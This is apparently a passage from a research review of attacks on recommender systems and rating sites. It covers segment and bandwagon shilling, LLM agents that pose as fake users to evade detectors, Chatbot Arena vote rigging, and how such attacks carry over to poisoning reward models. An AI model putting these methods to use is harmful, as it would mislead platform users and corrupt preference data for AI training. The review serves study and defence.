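| Average | Each one near its own average | Average ratings of many items | Strong on user-based systems, weak on item-based ones |
| Bandwagon | Best-sellers get top marks, others are random | Which items are best-sellers | About as strong as the average attack on user-based systems, weak on item-based ones |
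| Segment | One audience's favourites get top marks, others the lowest | What that audience likes | Strong on item-based systems, within that audience |

Item-based systems resist the first three attacks because they compare the ratings that each book has received. Eve can make up every rating in a fake user's profile, but that profile adds only one rating to any book's record.

The segment attack gets around this by giving the same high marks to the target and the audience's favourites, and low marks to everything else. This makes it look as if people who like the favourites also like the target. In Burke and colleagues' example of a similar attack aimed only at Alice, five fake profiles raised the measured similarity between her favourite book and Eve's book from −0.78 to 0.77.

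Mobasher and colleagues tried the segment attack on a database of 943 users, aiming it at people who had given high ratings to at least three of five films: *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. With fake profiles equal to 1% of the total, or about nine accounts, the item-based system recommended the target far more often to these horror fans than to users in general. The attack worked better on audiences with narrower tastes, but it also had a strong effect on people who liked only two of the films.

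Attackers may struggle to get more detailed knowledge. *Big enough to care not enough to scare!* (2020) tested what an attacker could learn by crawling a site's public pages. The crawled data were enough to reconstruct up to 65% of the neighbourhoods, but not to mount a successful attack in practice. The bandwagon and segment attacks are therefore more worrying than Eve's perfect copies, because they rely on information anyone can look up, such as a list of best-sellers or famous horror films.

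### Popular items as cover

In a bandwagon attack, the attacker rates popular items because many real users have rated them too, so a single fake profile overlaps with many of them. A profile that rated only obscure books would have nothing in common with most users and could not become their neighbour. Despite the name, the attack does not require anyone to support something because others do.

The target item can be completely unknown, and the attack would work just as well if every honest user ignored popularity. Burke and colleagues point out that the fake users don't have to rate the best-sellers highly. In their example, Alice dislikes one of the popular books, and some of the fake profiles match her by disliking it too.

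In that example the bandwagon attack did better than Eve's perfect copies, but mostly because there was so little data. The fake profiles shared only two rated books with Alice, and when two raters each give two books different ratings, the correlation is always 1 or −1. Working systems usually require more overlap, so in practice the fake profiles would have to rate more best-sellers.

### How much depends on the algorithm

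A proof by Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, shows that some algorithms limit the average damage however cleverly the attackers coordinate. It covers what they call linear algorithms. These build a statistical picture of users' tastes in which honest and fake profiles count in proportion to their numbers. If r is the share of profiles that are fake and n is the number of products a user has rated, then

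average distortion ≤ (1/n) · ln(1 / (1 − r)).

Distortion here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities, in this case the predictions with and without the fake data. The bound holds because honest profiles make up a share 1 − r of the data, so the mixed model gives any sequence of ratings at least 1 − r times the probability that an honest model would. That limits the total distortion to ln(1/(1 − r)), so the average per rating shrinks as the sequence gets longer. In effect, each rating from a real user adds evidence that the fake profiles don't describe that user.

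For ratings between 0 and 1, the bound means that the typical (root-mean-square) shift in a prediction is at most

√(ln(1 / (1 − r)) / 2n).

If 10% of profiles are fake and the user has given 22 ratings, the limit is 0.049, so a system that predicted likes and dislikes correctly 80% of the time would still be right at least 75% of the time. If half the profiles were fake, the limit would be 0.13. The formula uses the share of profiles that are fake, not their number, much as in Yang and colleagues' proofs about label flips.

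Nearest-neighbour systems like the one Alice used have no such guarantee. Yan and Van Roy construct a case in which every honest profile has a fake copy that repeats all its ratings and adds wrong ones for the products it left unrated. The copies always match a new user as well as the originals do, so no matter how many products the user rates, some copies remain in the neighbourhood and the typical shift stays at 0.24.

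They also tested the algorithms on real Netflix ratings, adding fake profiles that promoted half of the 500 films. The distortion stayed within the bound for a linear algorithm and for one that behaves linearly when it has enough data, but it far exceeded the bound for a nearest-neighbour algorithm.

The guarantee is weakest against a sparse attack, which concentrates on a few targets. The formula limits only the total distortion across the products a user rates, so an attacker could direct all of it at a single product. With 10% fake profiles, the prediction for that product could shift by as much as 0.23, and a longer rating history would not lower this limit. Yan and Van Roy state that they offer no guarantee for individual products.

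### Denser data

More honest ratings make attacks harder, at least on average. In *How Dataset Characteristics Affect the Robustness of Collaborative Recommendation Models*, Deldjoo, Di Noia and colleagues (2020) drew many smaller samples from three datasets and ran six types of attack on three algorithms, 97,200 simulations in total. They then used regression to find which features of a sample predicted the attacker's success. Attacks were consistently less successful on denser samples, those with ratings for a larger share of all possible user–item pairs. They were more successful when there were many users for each item, perhaps because the target then had fewer rivals to overtake. Together, six features explained more than 65% of the variation in attack success within each dataset.

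Density is an average over a whole dataset, so it is a poor guide to which users or items are exposed. The evidence on users is contradictory. An earlier study from the same group, *Assessing the Impact of a User-Item Collaborative Attack on Class of Users* (2019), found that more active users were safer on MovieLens, a film site, but less active users were safer on Yelp, a business-review site whose data were about 40 times sparser.

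### Attacks with a handful of accounts

In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to promote a target item while controlling only 0.05% of a platform's users, or 500 accounts on a site with a million. Researchers have often assumed that an attacker needs at least 1%, or 10,000 accounts. The method links the target to a second item, the trigger. The attacker first trains a stand-in recommender on available public data and uses it to find a trigger that is easy to promote to the intended audience. The fake users then interact with both items so that the real system learns to associate them. As the trigger rises in people's recommendations, the target rises too.

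On a dataset of Amazon book reviews, five fake accounts got the target book into the top 20 recommendations of 0.38% of the intended audience, and ten accounts did so for 1.14%. A more direct attack had no effect with either number of accounts. The figures reported for this audience are all multiples of about 0.095%, which suggests a group of roughly 1,050 users. If so, five fake accounts reached four real people and ten reached twelve.

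The indirect attack's advantage at the lowest rate is also fragile. When Mao and colleagues repeated the test on a randomly chosen audience, the indirect attack reached 0.19% of users and the direct one 0.15%, a difference within the spread between runs. With 0.1% fake accounts, the gap was clear, with the indirect attack reaching 0.74% of users and the direct one 0.31%. On a set of film ratings, a single fake account appeared to raise the target's reach from 5.8% to 6.2%, but two runs with no fake accounts differed by more than that. The experiments show that a few accounts can have a measurable effect on a small public dataset, but Mao and colleagues caution that the results don't show how the attack would perform on a large commercial platform.

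Language models have made fake profiles more convincing, though attacks don't necessarily need fewer of them. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent4SR, which uses GPT-4o-mini to simulate the fake users. The model invents a person who would love the target product, with an age, an occupation and hobbies. It then browses, rates and reviews other products as that person, and works the target's selling points into the reviews. For instance, a profile built to promote a computer monitor might praise a game controller for being "deeply immersive".

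By default, Agent4SR used fake users equal to 5% of the real ones, a hundred times the lowest rate in IndirectAD. On a books dataset with 3,441 users, that is about 172 accounts. Against a system that used only ratings, it put the target in the top 10 for 18.9% of users. The segment attack from 2005 scored less than a tenth of a percentage point lower, and it beat Agent4SR by the same measure on a dataset of pet supplies. Agent4SR had a clearer lead on one of the systems that also used reviews, although the numbers were tiny, at 1.1% of users against 0.7% for the best rival.

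On the books data, the same experiment reversed Lam and Riedl's ranking of the older attacks. The random attack reached 10% of users, and the better-informed average attack only 7%. Gu and colleagues attacked a system that represents each user and each item by a short list of learned numbers instead of using neighbours. Imitating each item's average rating helps a fake user become another user's neighbour, so it is apparently less useful against this kind of system.

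The stronger argument for Agent4SR is that its fake users are hard to detect. *TH-GNN* (2026) reports that they evade detectors that look only for odd text or only for odd rating patterns. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Vo and Nguyen, 2026) describes the newest version of the idea, which adds a central coordinator that directs a group of AI agents and adapts the campaign to the system under attack.

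### What carries over to comparisons

A reward model usually ignores who made each comparison, so an attacker has no equivalent of Alice's neighbourhood to take over. Lam and Riedl's fake users had to rate thousands of films to influence 22 of them. A dishonest rater of chatbot replies has influence from the first vote, because the loss treats every comparison alike, and copying ordinary tastes only helps the rater avoid detection. But the attacker can't choose the audience. A segment attack can reach horror fans and leave everyone else's recommendations mostly alone, whereas a poisoned reward model gives a reply the same score whoever asked for it.

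Collaborative filtering and reward models both generalise between similar items, but they measure similarity differently. In collaborative filtering, two films are similar if the same people rate them alike, so an attacker can make them look similar by rating them alike. The segment attack and IndirectAD both depend on this. A reward model bases similarity on the content of the replies. Voting for two unrelated replies may raise both scores, but it does little to make the model treat them as similar. The attacker has to find comparisons that already resemble the target, as Wu and colleagues did with their rank-by-distance method.

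Yan and Van Roy's guarantee doesn't transfer easily to reward models, because it relies on each user's own ratings to distinguish that user from the fake profiles. A reward model that serves everyone has no such individual record to correct it. The vulnerability of obscure films is a better guide, and it resembles the earlier example in which two flips overturned a pair that only three people had judged. However, a reward model can also draw on honest judgments of similar replies, and none of these recommender studies tested a reward model.

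These experiments also leave out the reactions of real users. The researchers added fake ratings and recalculated the predictions, but no honest user saw the altered recommendations and rated films in response. All the distortion they measured came from the algorithm, and any amplification by later users would add to it.

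## Why can a sparse attack do more damage than a broad one?

A false rating does more damage if it changes what other people look at next. On a site that steers visitors towards well-rated items, one false top rating can bring an obscure item a lot of attention, but if every item gets one, none stands out. Fujisaki and Yang (2026), in *Hijacking online reviews*, simulated such a site and report that two well-placed false ratings did more harm than false ratings spread over many items. They describe this comparison but don't show its results, so confidence in it depends heavily on whether their proposed mechanism is correct.

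### A review site with one dishonest reviewer

Their study is an agent-based simulation, in which researchers write rules for individual users and then run the simulation to see how the whole system behaves. *Understanding Longitudinal Dynamics of Recommender Systems with Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation* (Adomavicius, Leitner and colleagues, 2021) explains that academics use this method because they often have no access to large commercial recommenders and because long field experiments can be prohibitively expensive.

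The simulated site has 50 items, each with a hidden true quality. Honest users rate an item at its true quality plus some random noise, on a scale of one to five stars. Every item starts with 0, 2, 5 or 10 honest ratings. The attacker then gives five stars to the worst item and one star to the best. After that, more users arrive one at a time and choose what to rate, using a rule known as a softmax:

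P(choose item i) = e^(β·a_i) / Σ_j e^(β·a_j).

Here a_i is the item's displayed average and β is how strongly popularity affects users' choices. If β were zero, each item would have a 2% chance of being picked. At β = 2.5, the middle of the three settings that Fujisaki and Yang used, a user is about 12 times as likely to pick an item as one with a displayed average one star lower. The ratio is 4.5 at β = 1.5 and 55 at β = 4.0.

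Honest users in this simulation ignore the displayed score when rating an item. Popularity affects only which items they rate, so the simulation isolates the exposure effect. Fujisaki and Yang compared each attacked run with unattacked runs with the same settings. They measured how much further the displayed averages were from true quality, how many places the worst item rose and how many the best item fell.

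### A few honest ratings blunt the attack

At all three strengths of popularity, the attack increased the overall error most when the items had no earlier ratings. The extra error was much smaller with two earlier ratings per item, and close to negligible with five or ten. The worst item also climbed many places when there were no earlier ratings, but only a few when each item had five or ten.

A simplified calculation shows why the first few ratings matter so much. Suppose β is 2.5, and the other 49 items and any item without ratings all display 3.0 stars. Honest raters always give a bad item the two stars it deserves and a good item the four it deserves.

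| Earlier honest ratings | Bad item's share of the next choices, before and after a false 5 | Good item's share, before and after a false 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% → 75% | 2% → 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.17% → 2% | 20% → 2% |
| 5 | 0.17% → 0.58% | 20% → 6.6% |
| 10 | 0.17% → 0.33% | 20% → 11% |

If a bad item has no earlier ratings, a single false 5 makes it display 5.0 stars, and it draws three-quarters of the next choices. If it already has ten honest 2s, the same false 5 raises its average only from 2.0 to 2.27. Its share of attention doubles but is still only a sixth of an average item's.

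Obscure films were also easy to promote in Lam and Riedl's study, but the fake users changed only the recommender's calculation, whereas the false rating here works by attracting honest people.

The good item is less well protected. Even with ten earlier ratings, a single false rating of 1 nearly halves the attention it receives. Fujisaki and Yang's measures would largely fail to capture this, because they track errors and ranks, and an item can lose half its visitors without changing rank.

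The damage also depends on how strongly popularity affects people's choices. A false 5 on an unrated item draws 29% of the next choices at β = 1.5 and 98% at β = 4.0. Fujisaki and Yang treat 1.5 as weak, but it still gives the item about 15 times an equal share, so we can infer little from their results about sites where popularity affects choices only slightly.

### Why rating everything does less

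In the broad attack, the same dishonest reviewer rates many items, pushing bad ones up and good ones down. Fujisaki and Yang call this "surprisingly inefficient". They argue that this is because popularity amplifies differences between displayed scores, and attacking many items at once partly flattens those differences.

Under the softmax rule, each target gains less as the attacker adds more targets. One unrated item with a false 5 draws 75% of the next choices. With five such items, each draws 19%. With 25, each draws 4%, and with all 50, each draws 2%, the same as with no attack.

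Boosting more items raises their combined share of the next choices but lowers the average share each one gets. Together, the boosted items draw 75% of the next choices when there is one, 94% when there are five and 99% when there are 25. An attacker who wants a particular item to stand out would therefore do better to concentrate on it, while one who wants people to see more bad items might do better to boost many.

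This makes the claim about overall error hard to assess. False ratings on dozens of items should initially distort far more averages than false ratings on two. The sparse attack could cause more error in the end only if honest users repaired the broad attack's damage much faster. That is possible, because a broad attack spreads attention over many items that need correcting, but Fujisaki and Yang give no figures for it and write that they are still preparing the comparison as supplementary material.

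Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019), in *The Few-get-richer*, offer separate support for the idea that fewer can be better. They studied sites that rank items by popularity and carry a few distinct classes of item, such as left-leaning and right-leaning news. They proved that the fewer items a class has, the more traffic those items attract in total, under certain conditions, including that people tend to click on whatever ranks highest and differ in which class they prefer. They also tested this prediction in an online experiment with human participants.

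Suppose 30 of a site's first 100 visitors want right-leaning news and the other 70 divide evenly among seven left-leaning outlets. If there is only one right-leaning outlet, it gets 30 clicks against 10 for each rival and takes the top place, and then visitors with no strong preference click on it too. If there are three right-leaning outlets, each gets 10 clicks and none stands out. Under the softmax rule, the boosted items' combined share always grows with their number, so this effect doesn't occur. The advantage of a sparse attack may therefore be greater on a site that shows a ranked list than Fujisaki and Yang's rule implies.

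Concentrating false votes doesn't always work better, though. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) added simulated false votes to the real voting records of a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. An attacker who voted falsely only when the target chatbot appeared could use only about 1% of contests. Rigging every contest to promote the same chatbot was far more efficient, because the Bradley–Terry model links all the scores, so a vote between two rivals can also move the target's rank.

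### Promotion should fade and demotion should last

Fujisaki and Yang found that the sparse attack raised the worst item more reliably than it lowered the best one. The softmax rule suggests the opposite, because honest raters are drawn to a falsely promoted item and discover that it is bad, whereas nobody looks at a falsely demoted item and discovers that it is good.

The next table continues the earlier example, starting from two unrated items. It shows the average number of choices later users make before each item receives its next honest rating.

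| Honest ratings since the attack | Bad item's average | Choices until its next rating | Good item's average | Choices until its next rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 7,270 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 15 | 2.5 | 172 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 50 | 3.0 | 50 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 93 | 3.25 | 27 |

The first honest rating of 2 cuts the bad item's share of choices from 75% to about 7%, and the next cuts it to 2%. The bad item's advantage over the other items is gone after about 16 choices. The good item needs more than 7,400 choices to get back to the same level. If only 500 more users came to the site, there would be a 93% chance that none of them rated the good item.

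*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) supports this reasoning with a theorem. It proves that when a process gathers more data on options that have done well so far, the average score of each option will, in expectation, be at or below its true value. The theorem requires that an option chosen with a low average would also have been chosen with a higher one, and that the exact scores of an option that isn't chosen don't affect the choice among the others. The softmax rule meets both conditions.

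One of their examples can be worked by hand. Suppose half of all raters like item A and half like item B. One person rates A, another rates B, and a third rates whichever is ahead, or A if they are tied. The expected share of favourable ratings is then 43.75% for each item, although the true figure is 50%. If A's first rating is favourable, the third person rates A again, and its average tends to fall towards 50%. If A's first rating is unfavourable and B's is favourable, the third person rates B, so A's average stays at zero.

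*How Endogenous Crowd Formation Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues, 2018) found the same tendency in more than 80 million online ratings, where items with high averages tended to attract more new ratings than items with low ones. Its simulations showed that this pushes averages below true quality, especially for items with few ratings, and the predicted pattern also appeared in an experiment and in large sets of online ratings. These studies involved no attackers, but the same reasoning should apply because a false 5 or 1 acts like extreme good or bad luck.

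Incomplete correction can't explain why promotion was the more robust harm in the simulation. Honest raters pull the bad item down only until it stops standing out. At 3.0 stars it gets no more attention than any other item, so further corrections come slowly. It may leave the top but settle in the middle of the ranking, some 20 places above where it belongs. However, the same rule predicts an even larger and more lasting fall for the good item.

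Another possibility arises because the paper describes the honest ratings inconsistently. In one passage, users choose which item to rate. In another, Fujisaki and Yang write that they generated a fixed number of further honest ratings for each item. If every item received the same number, the good item would get its honest ratings however low its score, and could recover. But a false 5 on a two-star item and a false 1 on a four-star item would then do equal damage. Contrarian users, who differ from others only in what they choose to rate, would have no effect, but they do have an effect in the reported results.

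Neither description accounts for the finding, and it is safer to treat it as a feature of this simulation than as a general rule about popularity. Fujisaki and Yang have promised to release their code, which should show how the later ratings worked. They acknowledge that they modelled one attacker who acts once, near the start, and that true quality can't be observed directly on real platforms. Their simulated attacker, though, knows for certain which items are best and worst. The study used no human data, so every setting for the strength of popularity is an assumption.

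### Users who avoid what is popular

Some of the simulated users are contrarians, who prefer to rate items with low averages. The idea comes from consumer research, which has found that people sometimes avoid products they associate with groups unlike their own. Fujisaki and Yang varied the share of contrarians from 0% to 50%. Most of the reduction in overall error came as the share rose to 10%, and the error had largely leveled off by 30%.

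The choice rule helps explain why a few contrarians are enough. A contrarian would pick the unrated good item that has just received a false 1 75% of the time, just as a conformist would pick an item with a false 5. If one user in ten is a contrarian, the item draws about 7.5% of all choices, and its next honest rating comes after about 13 choices instead of 7,270. Going from no contrarians to 10% of users means the item is chosen about 550 times as often, while going from 10% to 50% increases that rate only fivefold.

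Fujisaki and Yang found that contrarians mainly held back the worst item and protected the best one less strongly and less regularly, although the reasoning above implies that they should be especially good at rescuing good items. They suggest that contrarians don't necessarily rediscover an item that has lost its visibility. This is hard to reconcile with their own rule, under which contrarians seek out the items with the lowest scores.

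A better explanation may be that neither conformists nor contrarians pay much attention to the middle of the ranking. If the good item had two honest 4s before the attack, a false 1 lowers it to 3.0 stars. Conformists focus on higher-rated items, and contrarians on items that honest users have already rated poorly. This would fit the results, in which contrarians helped the best item somewhat when there were no earlier ratings and less consistently once there were two or more.

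This explanation would also fit contrarians' effect on the bad item. Conformists mostly stop choosing the item once its average drops below its rivals'. At 2.75 stars, it draws 1.1% of conformists' choices and 3.7% of contrarians', so contrarians can finish correcting its average.

### When popularity is a count

The discussion so far covers displayed averages, which honest users can lower. Many sites instead rank items by total views, likes or sales, which only grow. A bad item that gains visibility on such a site may keep collecting clicks from people who are merely curious.

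In *CoSimRec*, Li, Shao and Lyu (2026) simulated this kind of feedback using data from a news service, a film site and a music site. Each simulation had 200 agents, 1,000 items and 30 rounds of top-ten recommendations. Coordinated accounts interacted with 40 target items. Ordinary users could click, like, comment on or share recommended items, and none of these actions counts against an item.

Li and colleagues measured the share of ordinary users' recommendation lists that the targets filled, then subtracted the share from a matched run without the attack. The table gives the difference in percentage points for their stronger attack, in which the accounts made 1,120 interactions.

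| How the system ranks items | News | Films | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| By popularity | 2.6 | 14.1 | 47.0 |
| By popularity, personal match, freshness and other signals | 8.4 | 15.6 | 39.4 |

The attack had no effect under random ranking, so the coordinated activity mattered only when the system used it to decide what to recommend. Under popularity ranking on the music data, 4% of the catalogue came to fill nearly half of the places in people's lists. The difference between news and music is large, and Li and colleagues offer only hypotheses about why. One is that people return repeatedly to the same artists, so popularity builds up for longer.

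These results support the exposure effect, but they don't show that sparse attacks beat broad ones. Li and colleagues compared their concentrated attack with one that scattered interactions across accounts and over time. The concentrated attack gained more exposure, but it also used about twice as many interactions (1,120 against 552), and they note that the comparison can't separate the effect of timing from that of volume.

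The number of fake accounts needed also depended on the recommender. Li and colleagues tested LightGCN, which learns from the network of links between users and items, on nine target films. Fake profiles that connected a target to popular films gave it almost no boost until they made up 20% of users, and at 25% the gain was about 3.5 percentage points. Profiles that interacted only with the target produced gains near zero throughout. A reviewer who placed two ratings would have little effect on a system of this kind.

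Gu, Cao and Fang (2026), in *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms*, found that fake negative reviews pushed the targeted apps higher up Apple's App Store charts, possibly because even a one-star review adds to an app's visible activity. If so, a count of reviews can promote an item that the attacker meant to demote.

For preference data, the more lasting danger therefore depends on which measure of popularity a site displays. The share of comparisons an output has won behaves like an average, since honest voters who see an overrated output can vote against it. The more lasting danger is then that a good output disappears from view. Honest voters can't correct a running total of likes in this way, so a bad output staying on top becomes the more lasting danger.

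### One bot among a hundred agents

Fujisaki and Yang partly build on an earlier finding that a single account can influence a whole population through a recommender. In *Indirect causal influence of a single bot on opinion dynamics*, Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian (2022) simulated 100 agents whose opinions ran from 0 to 1, and added one bot whose opinion stayed fixed. The bot could reach the agents only through recommendations, yet it shifted their average opinion by 5%.

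The same team found a larger effect in a revised simulation, described in *Bots influence opinion dynamics without direct human‑bot interaction* (2022). The recommender learned from everyone's past behaviour which posts an agent was likely to engage with. Agents tended to engage with opinions close to their own or far from neutral. The bot held an opinion of 0.8 while the agents started at about 0.5 on average, and its presence moved the average by more than ten percentage points. Only about two agents engaged with the bot's posts in each round. The rest of its influence came from agents who had already shifted and from changes in what the recommender had learned.

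In some runs the whole population drifted towards 0, and in others towards 1. A ten-point shift in the average could therefore mean that every agent moved a little, or that the bot switched roughly one run in ten from one extreme to the other and had little effect on the rest.

Unlike Fujisaki and Yang's attacker, the bot also keeps posting. When Pescetelli and colleagues removed it after 40 rounds, its direct influence dropped at once, and by round 100 the remaining shift in opinion was far smaller than when the bot had stayed. A false rating doesn't need to be repeated because it stays in the item's record, although honest ratings can dilute it.

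## Does seeing a score change how people vote?

A visible score changes how people vote, but seems to do so more by directing their attention than by changing their opinions. In the best experiment, one false upvote raised a comment's final score by 25%, or about half a point on a typical comment, partly because more people voted. None of the experiments described here shows people approving of something they would plainly have rejected without the score.

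Fujisaki and Yang's simulation left out the judgement effect. If real voters lean towards the score they see, they will repair the damage from a false rating more slowly than the simulated users did, or even add to it.

### Forty-eight songs and eight worlds

In 2004 and 2005, visitors to a website called Music Lab could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Salganik, Dodds and Watts used the site to test how visible popularity affects success (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, 2006). They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and divided them between two experiments. In each, about a fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were split among eight "worlds" of about 700 people and also saw how many times earlier visitors in their own world had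 downloaded each song.

Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, yet different songs did well in different worlds, so quality alone did not decide success. Popular songs also took a larger share of the downloads than they did among visitors who saw no counts. Quality still mattered, because the songs that did best without counts rarely did badly with them, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

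In the first experiment, each visitor saw the songs in random order. In the second, visitors who saw counts also saw the most downloaded songs at the top. Success was more unequal and less predictable in the second experiment, which suggests that position added to the effect of the counts.

The first experiment listed the songs in random order, which removed the effect of position but not the whole exposure effect, because a high count could still attract a click. Visitors had to click on a song to hear it, and on average they heard fewer than four of the 48. The judgement effect would show up later, when visitors who had heard a song decided whether to download it. The percentages in this table are calculated from the published totals.

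| | Listens | Downloads | Downloads per listen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, counts visible | 21,971 | 6,626 | 30.2% |
| Random order, no counts | 5,394 | 1,578 | 29.3% |
| Sorted by downloads, counts visible | 20,217 | 8,106 | 40.1% |
| Random order, no counts (second experiment) | 5,643 | 2,192 | 38.8% |

Seeing the counts barely changed how often listeners downloaded the songs they heard. These totals could hide a push towards popular songs and an equal push away from unpopular ones, but a closer analysis by Krumme and colleagues found that the counts influenced which songs people chose to hear, not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it (reported by Epstein, Groh and colleagues, 2021, in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*). Music Lab is therefore mainly evidence for the exposure effect. It may also understate how easily people's votes can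 shift, because someone who downloads a song gets to keep it and so has more reason to choose carefully than someone who only votes.

Early downloads were especially important. *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market* (Colbaugh, Glass and Ormerod, 2009) reanalysed ten Music Lab worlds with strong social influence. In nine of them, the song that was ahead when downloads first became lopsided, within about the first 5% of the world's history, was the eventual winner. Among the five most successful songs in each world, share after 15% of the history explained about 80% of the variation in final share. Popularity among listeners who saw no download counts explained less than half, which suggests that early leaders didn't succeed only because they were good songs.

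### When the popularity is false

The 2006 worlds contained only genuine downloads. In a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008), the researchers inverted the songs' true popularity, so that visitors saw high counts on songs that earlier visitors had rarely downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The best songs, however, recovered in the long run, according to Epstein and colleagues' summary.

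Visitors to these worlds also downloaded fewer songs overall. This is consistent with the exposure effect, since the false counts led people to listen to songs they didn't like, and they then didn't download them. If the counts had also changed people's judgments of the songs, they should have downloaded more of the bad ones.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery can happen. Even if many people follow the crowd, some resist and choose the better option. Their choices raise its visible popularity, which gives others a reason to choose it, until it overtakes its rival. This depends on enough people initially finding the better option.

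The sequel comes closest in this literature to an attack on displayed popularity, but it rearranged the whole list. It doesn't show what would happen if somebody inflated the count of one bad song and left the other 47 alone.

### One false vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested something much closer to a sparse attack. The experiment covered 101,281 new comments posted over five months on an unnamed news discussion site. The researchers gave some comments, chosen at random, a single false upvote or downvote and kept the rest as a control group.

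The false upvote raised final scores by 25% on average. It also made a comment 30% more likely to reach a score of 10 or more, which was rare on a site where the average was 1.9. For an average comment, a 25% rise is about half a point, so two false upvotes on different comments would together lead to roughly one additional point from genuine votes.

A false downvote had no lasting effect on average. Readers who saw one were more likely to downvote too, but even more likely to upvote, apparently to correct a score they thought undeserved.

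The site listed comments by time, not by score, so a false vote couldn't move a comment up or down the page. That makes this a better test of the judgement effect than Music Lab, but it doesn't fully isolate that effect. The false votes also made more people vote, which can raise a score even if nobody's judgement changes. Suppose a comment would normally get six upvotes and four downvotes, for a score of 2. If 15 people vote instead of ten, and the share of upvotes stays the same, it gets nine upvotes and six downvotes, for a score of 3.

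In a blog post, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) explains how the team tried to separate the two. They followed the same users over time and found little sign that a false vote attracted a different kind of voter, but it did change the proportion of upvotes that groups of users gave. Taylor concludes that changed opinions were "at least one significant component" of the effect. Aral's account, in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Problem With Online Ratings*, goes further, describing negative raters turning into positive ones. Taylor's wording is safer. Some of the 25% came from higher turnout, so that figure is better read as an upper limit on how much one upvote changed users' judgement on that site than as an estimate.

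### Downvotes that lasted

Experiments on Reddit, a much larger discussion site, gave different results. In *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015), a program gave each of a set of new posts an upvote, a downvote or no vote at random between September 2013 and January 2014. It recorded the scores four days later, and the team subtracted their own vote before comparing them. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) added a parallel experiment on comments.

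| | News site comments | Reddit posts | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 101,281 | 93,019 | 96,486 |
| Order on the page | By time | By score | By score, among replies to the same post or comment |
| Average effect of a false upvote | +25% | +11% | No significant change |
| Average effect of a false downvote | No lasting change | −5% | −37% |
| Effect on the chance of a high score | Upvote: +30% for reaching 10 | Upvote: +25% for reaching 2,000 | Downvote: −47% for reaching 2,000 |

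The percentages aren't directly comparable across sites. At least half of the Reddit posts finished with a score of 2 or less while a few reached the thousands, so the average depends heavily on those few. The differences in average post scores were statistically clear only when the team excluded the top 1% of posts, although rank-based tests detected differences in the full data. The false upvote didn't change the final score of a typical post, while the false downvote lowered it from 2 to 1.

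Glenski and Weninger attribute most of the rise in post scores to visibility. An upvoted post moves up the page, where more people see it and vote on it, and most votes on Reddit are upvotes. If they are right, the experiment on posts provides little evidence about the judgement effect, because scores would have risen about as much if nobody had looked at them.

### Why the two sites differ

The most likely reason that downvotes had a lasting effect on Reddit is that they hid comments from readers. On the news site, a comment with an unfair downvote stayed in place, and readers could vote it back up. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments on a post by default, and Glenski and Weninger suggest that in a busy discussion a single downvote may push a new comment out of sight, so that readers who might have corrected its score never see it. The falsely demoted item in Fujisaki and Yang's simulation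 should be harmed in the same way. But Glenski and Weninger didn't record where each comment stood on the page, so they couldn't check this explanation.

Friendship may also have played a part. The news site let users name friends, and Aral reports that people were quick to upvote a friend's badly rated comment. Reddit users mostly deal with strangers. Glenski and Weninger found that over 99.9% of comments answered someone the writer had never replied to before.

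Some Reddit voters may not have seen a score. In 2013 Reddit began letting each community's moderators hide the scores of new comments for a set time, as Aral mentions. The experiment started that September. While a score was hidden, a false vote could influence people only by changing the comment's position.

The comment data also have a flaw. The program was supposed to choose among the three treatments with equal probability, but 35,704 comments got an upvote, 31,830 got a downvote and 28,952 got no vote. Chance would almost never produce groups that unequal, so comments may have dropped out of the data at different rates across treatments, which could have distorted the 37% figure. (The paper's introduction gives a larger total of 128,316 comments, which matches the sum of the three groups if the downvoted group is counted twice.) The groups in the experiment on posts were as equal as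 expected.

On balance, the news site gives the better estimate of the judgement effect, and Reddit shows what can happen when the exposure effect is added. Few readers of the news site felt a need to correct false praise, so it lasted. On Reddit, false criticism lasted, probably because few readers had the chance to correct it.

### Position or score?

Several studies have tried to measure the two influences separately. Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, used voting records from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites that show each answer's score and put the highest-scoring answers first. A simple analysis of such records exaggerates the influence of early votes, because a good answer collects votes both early and late. Early votes therefore predict later ones even if voters ignore the score.

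Dev and colleagues addressed this with instrumental variables, a method from economics. An instrument is something that changes an answer's early votes but has no other connection with its later ones. If later votes still rise and fall with the instrument, the early votes must be responsible. They found that ordinary regression overstated the influence of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 and understated the effect of an answer's initial position by a factor of up to 1.9.

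These estimates depend on the instruments being valid, which the data can only partly confirm. The influence of early votes also varied between communities. Even after accounting for position, a high score may encourage people to read an answer as well as to approve of it, so the figures don't isolate the score's effect on judgement.

Experiments agree that an item's position in a list matters more than its visible votes. Epstein and colleagues describe two such experiments. In one by Hogg and Lerman, position had twice the impact of the visible votes. In the other, by Abeliuk and colleagues, the ranking made success less predictable than the visible votes did.

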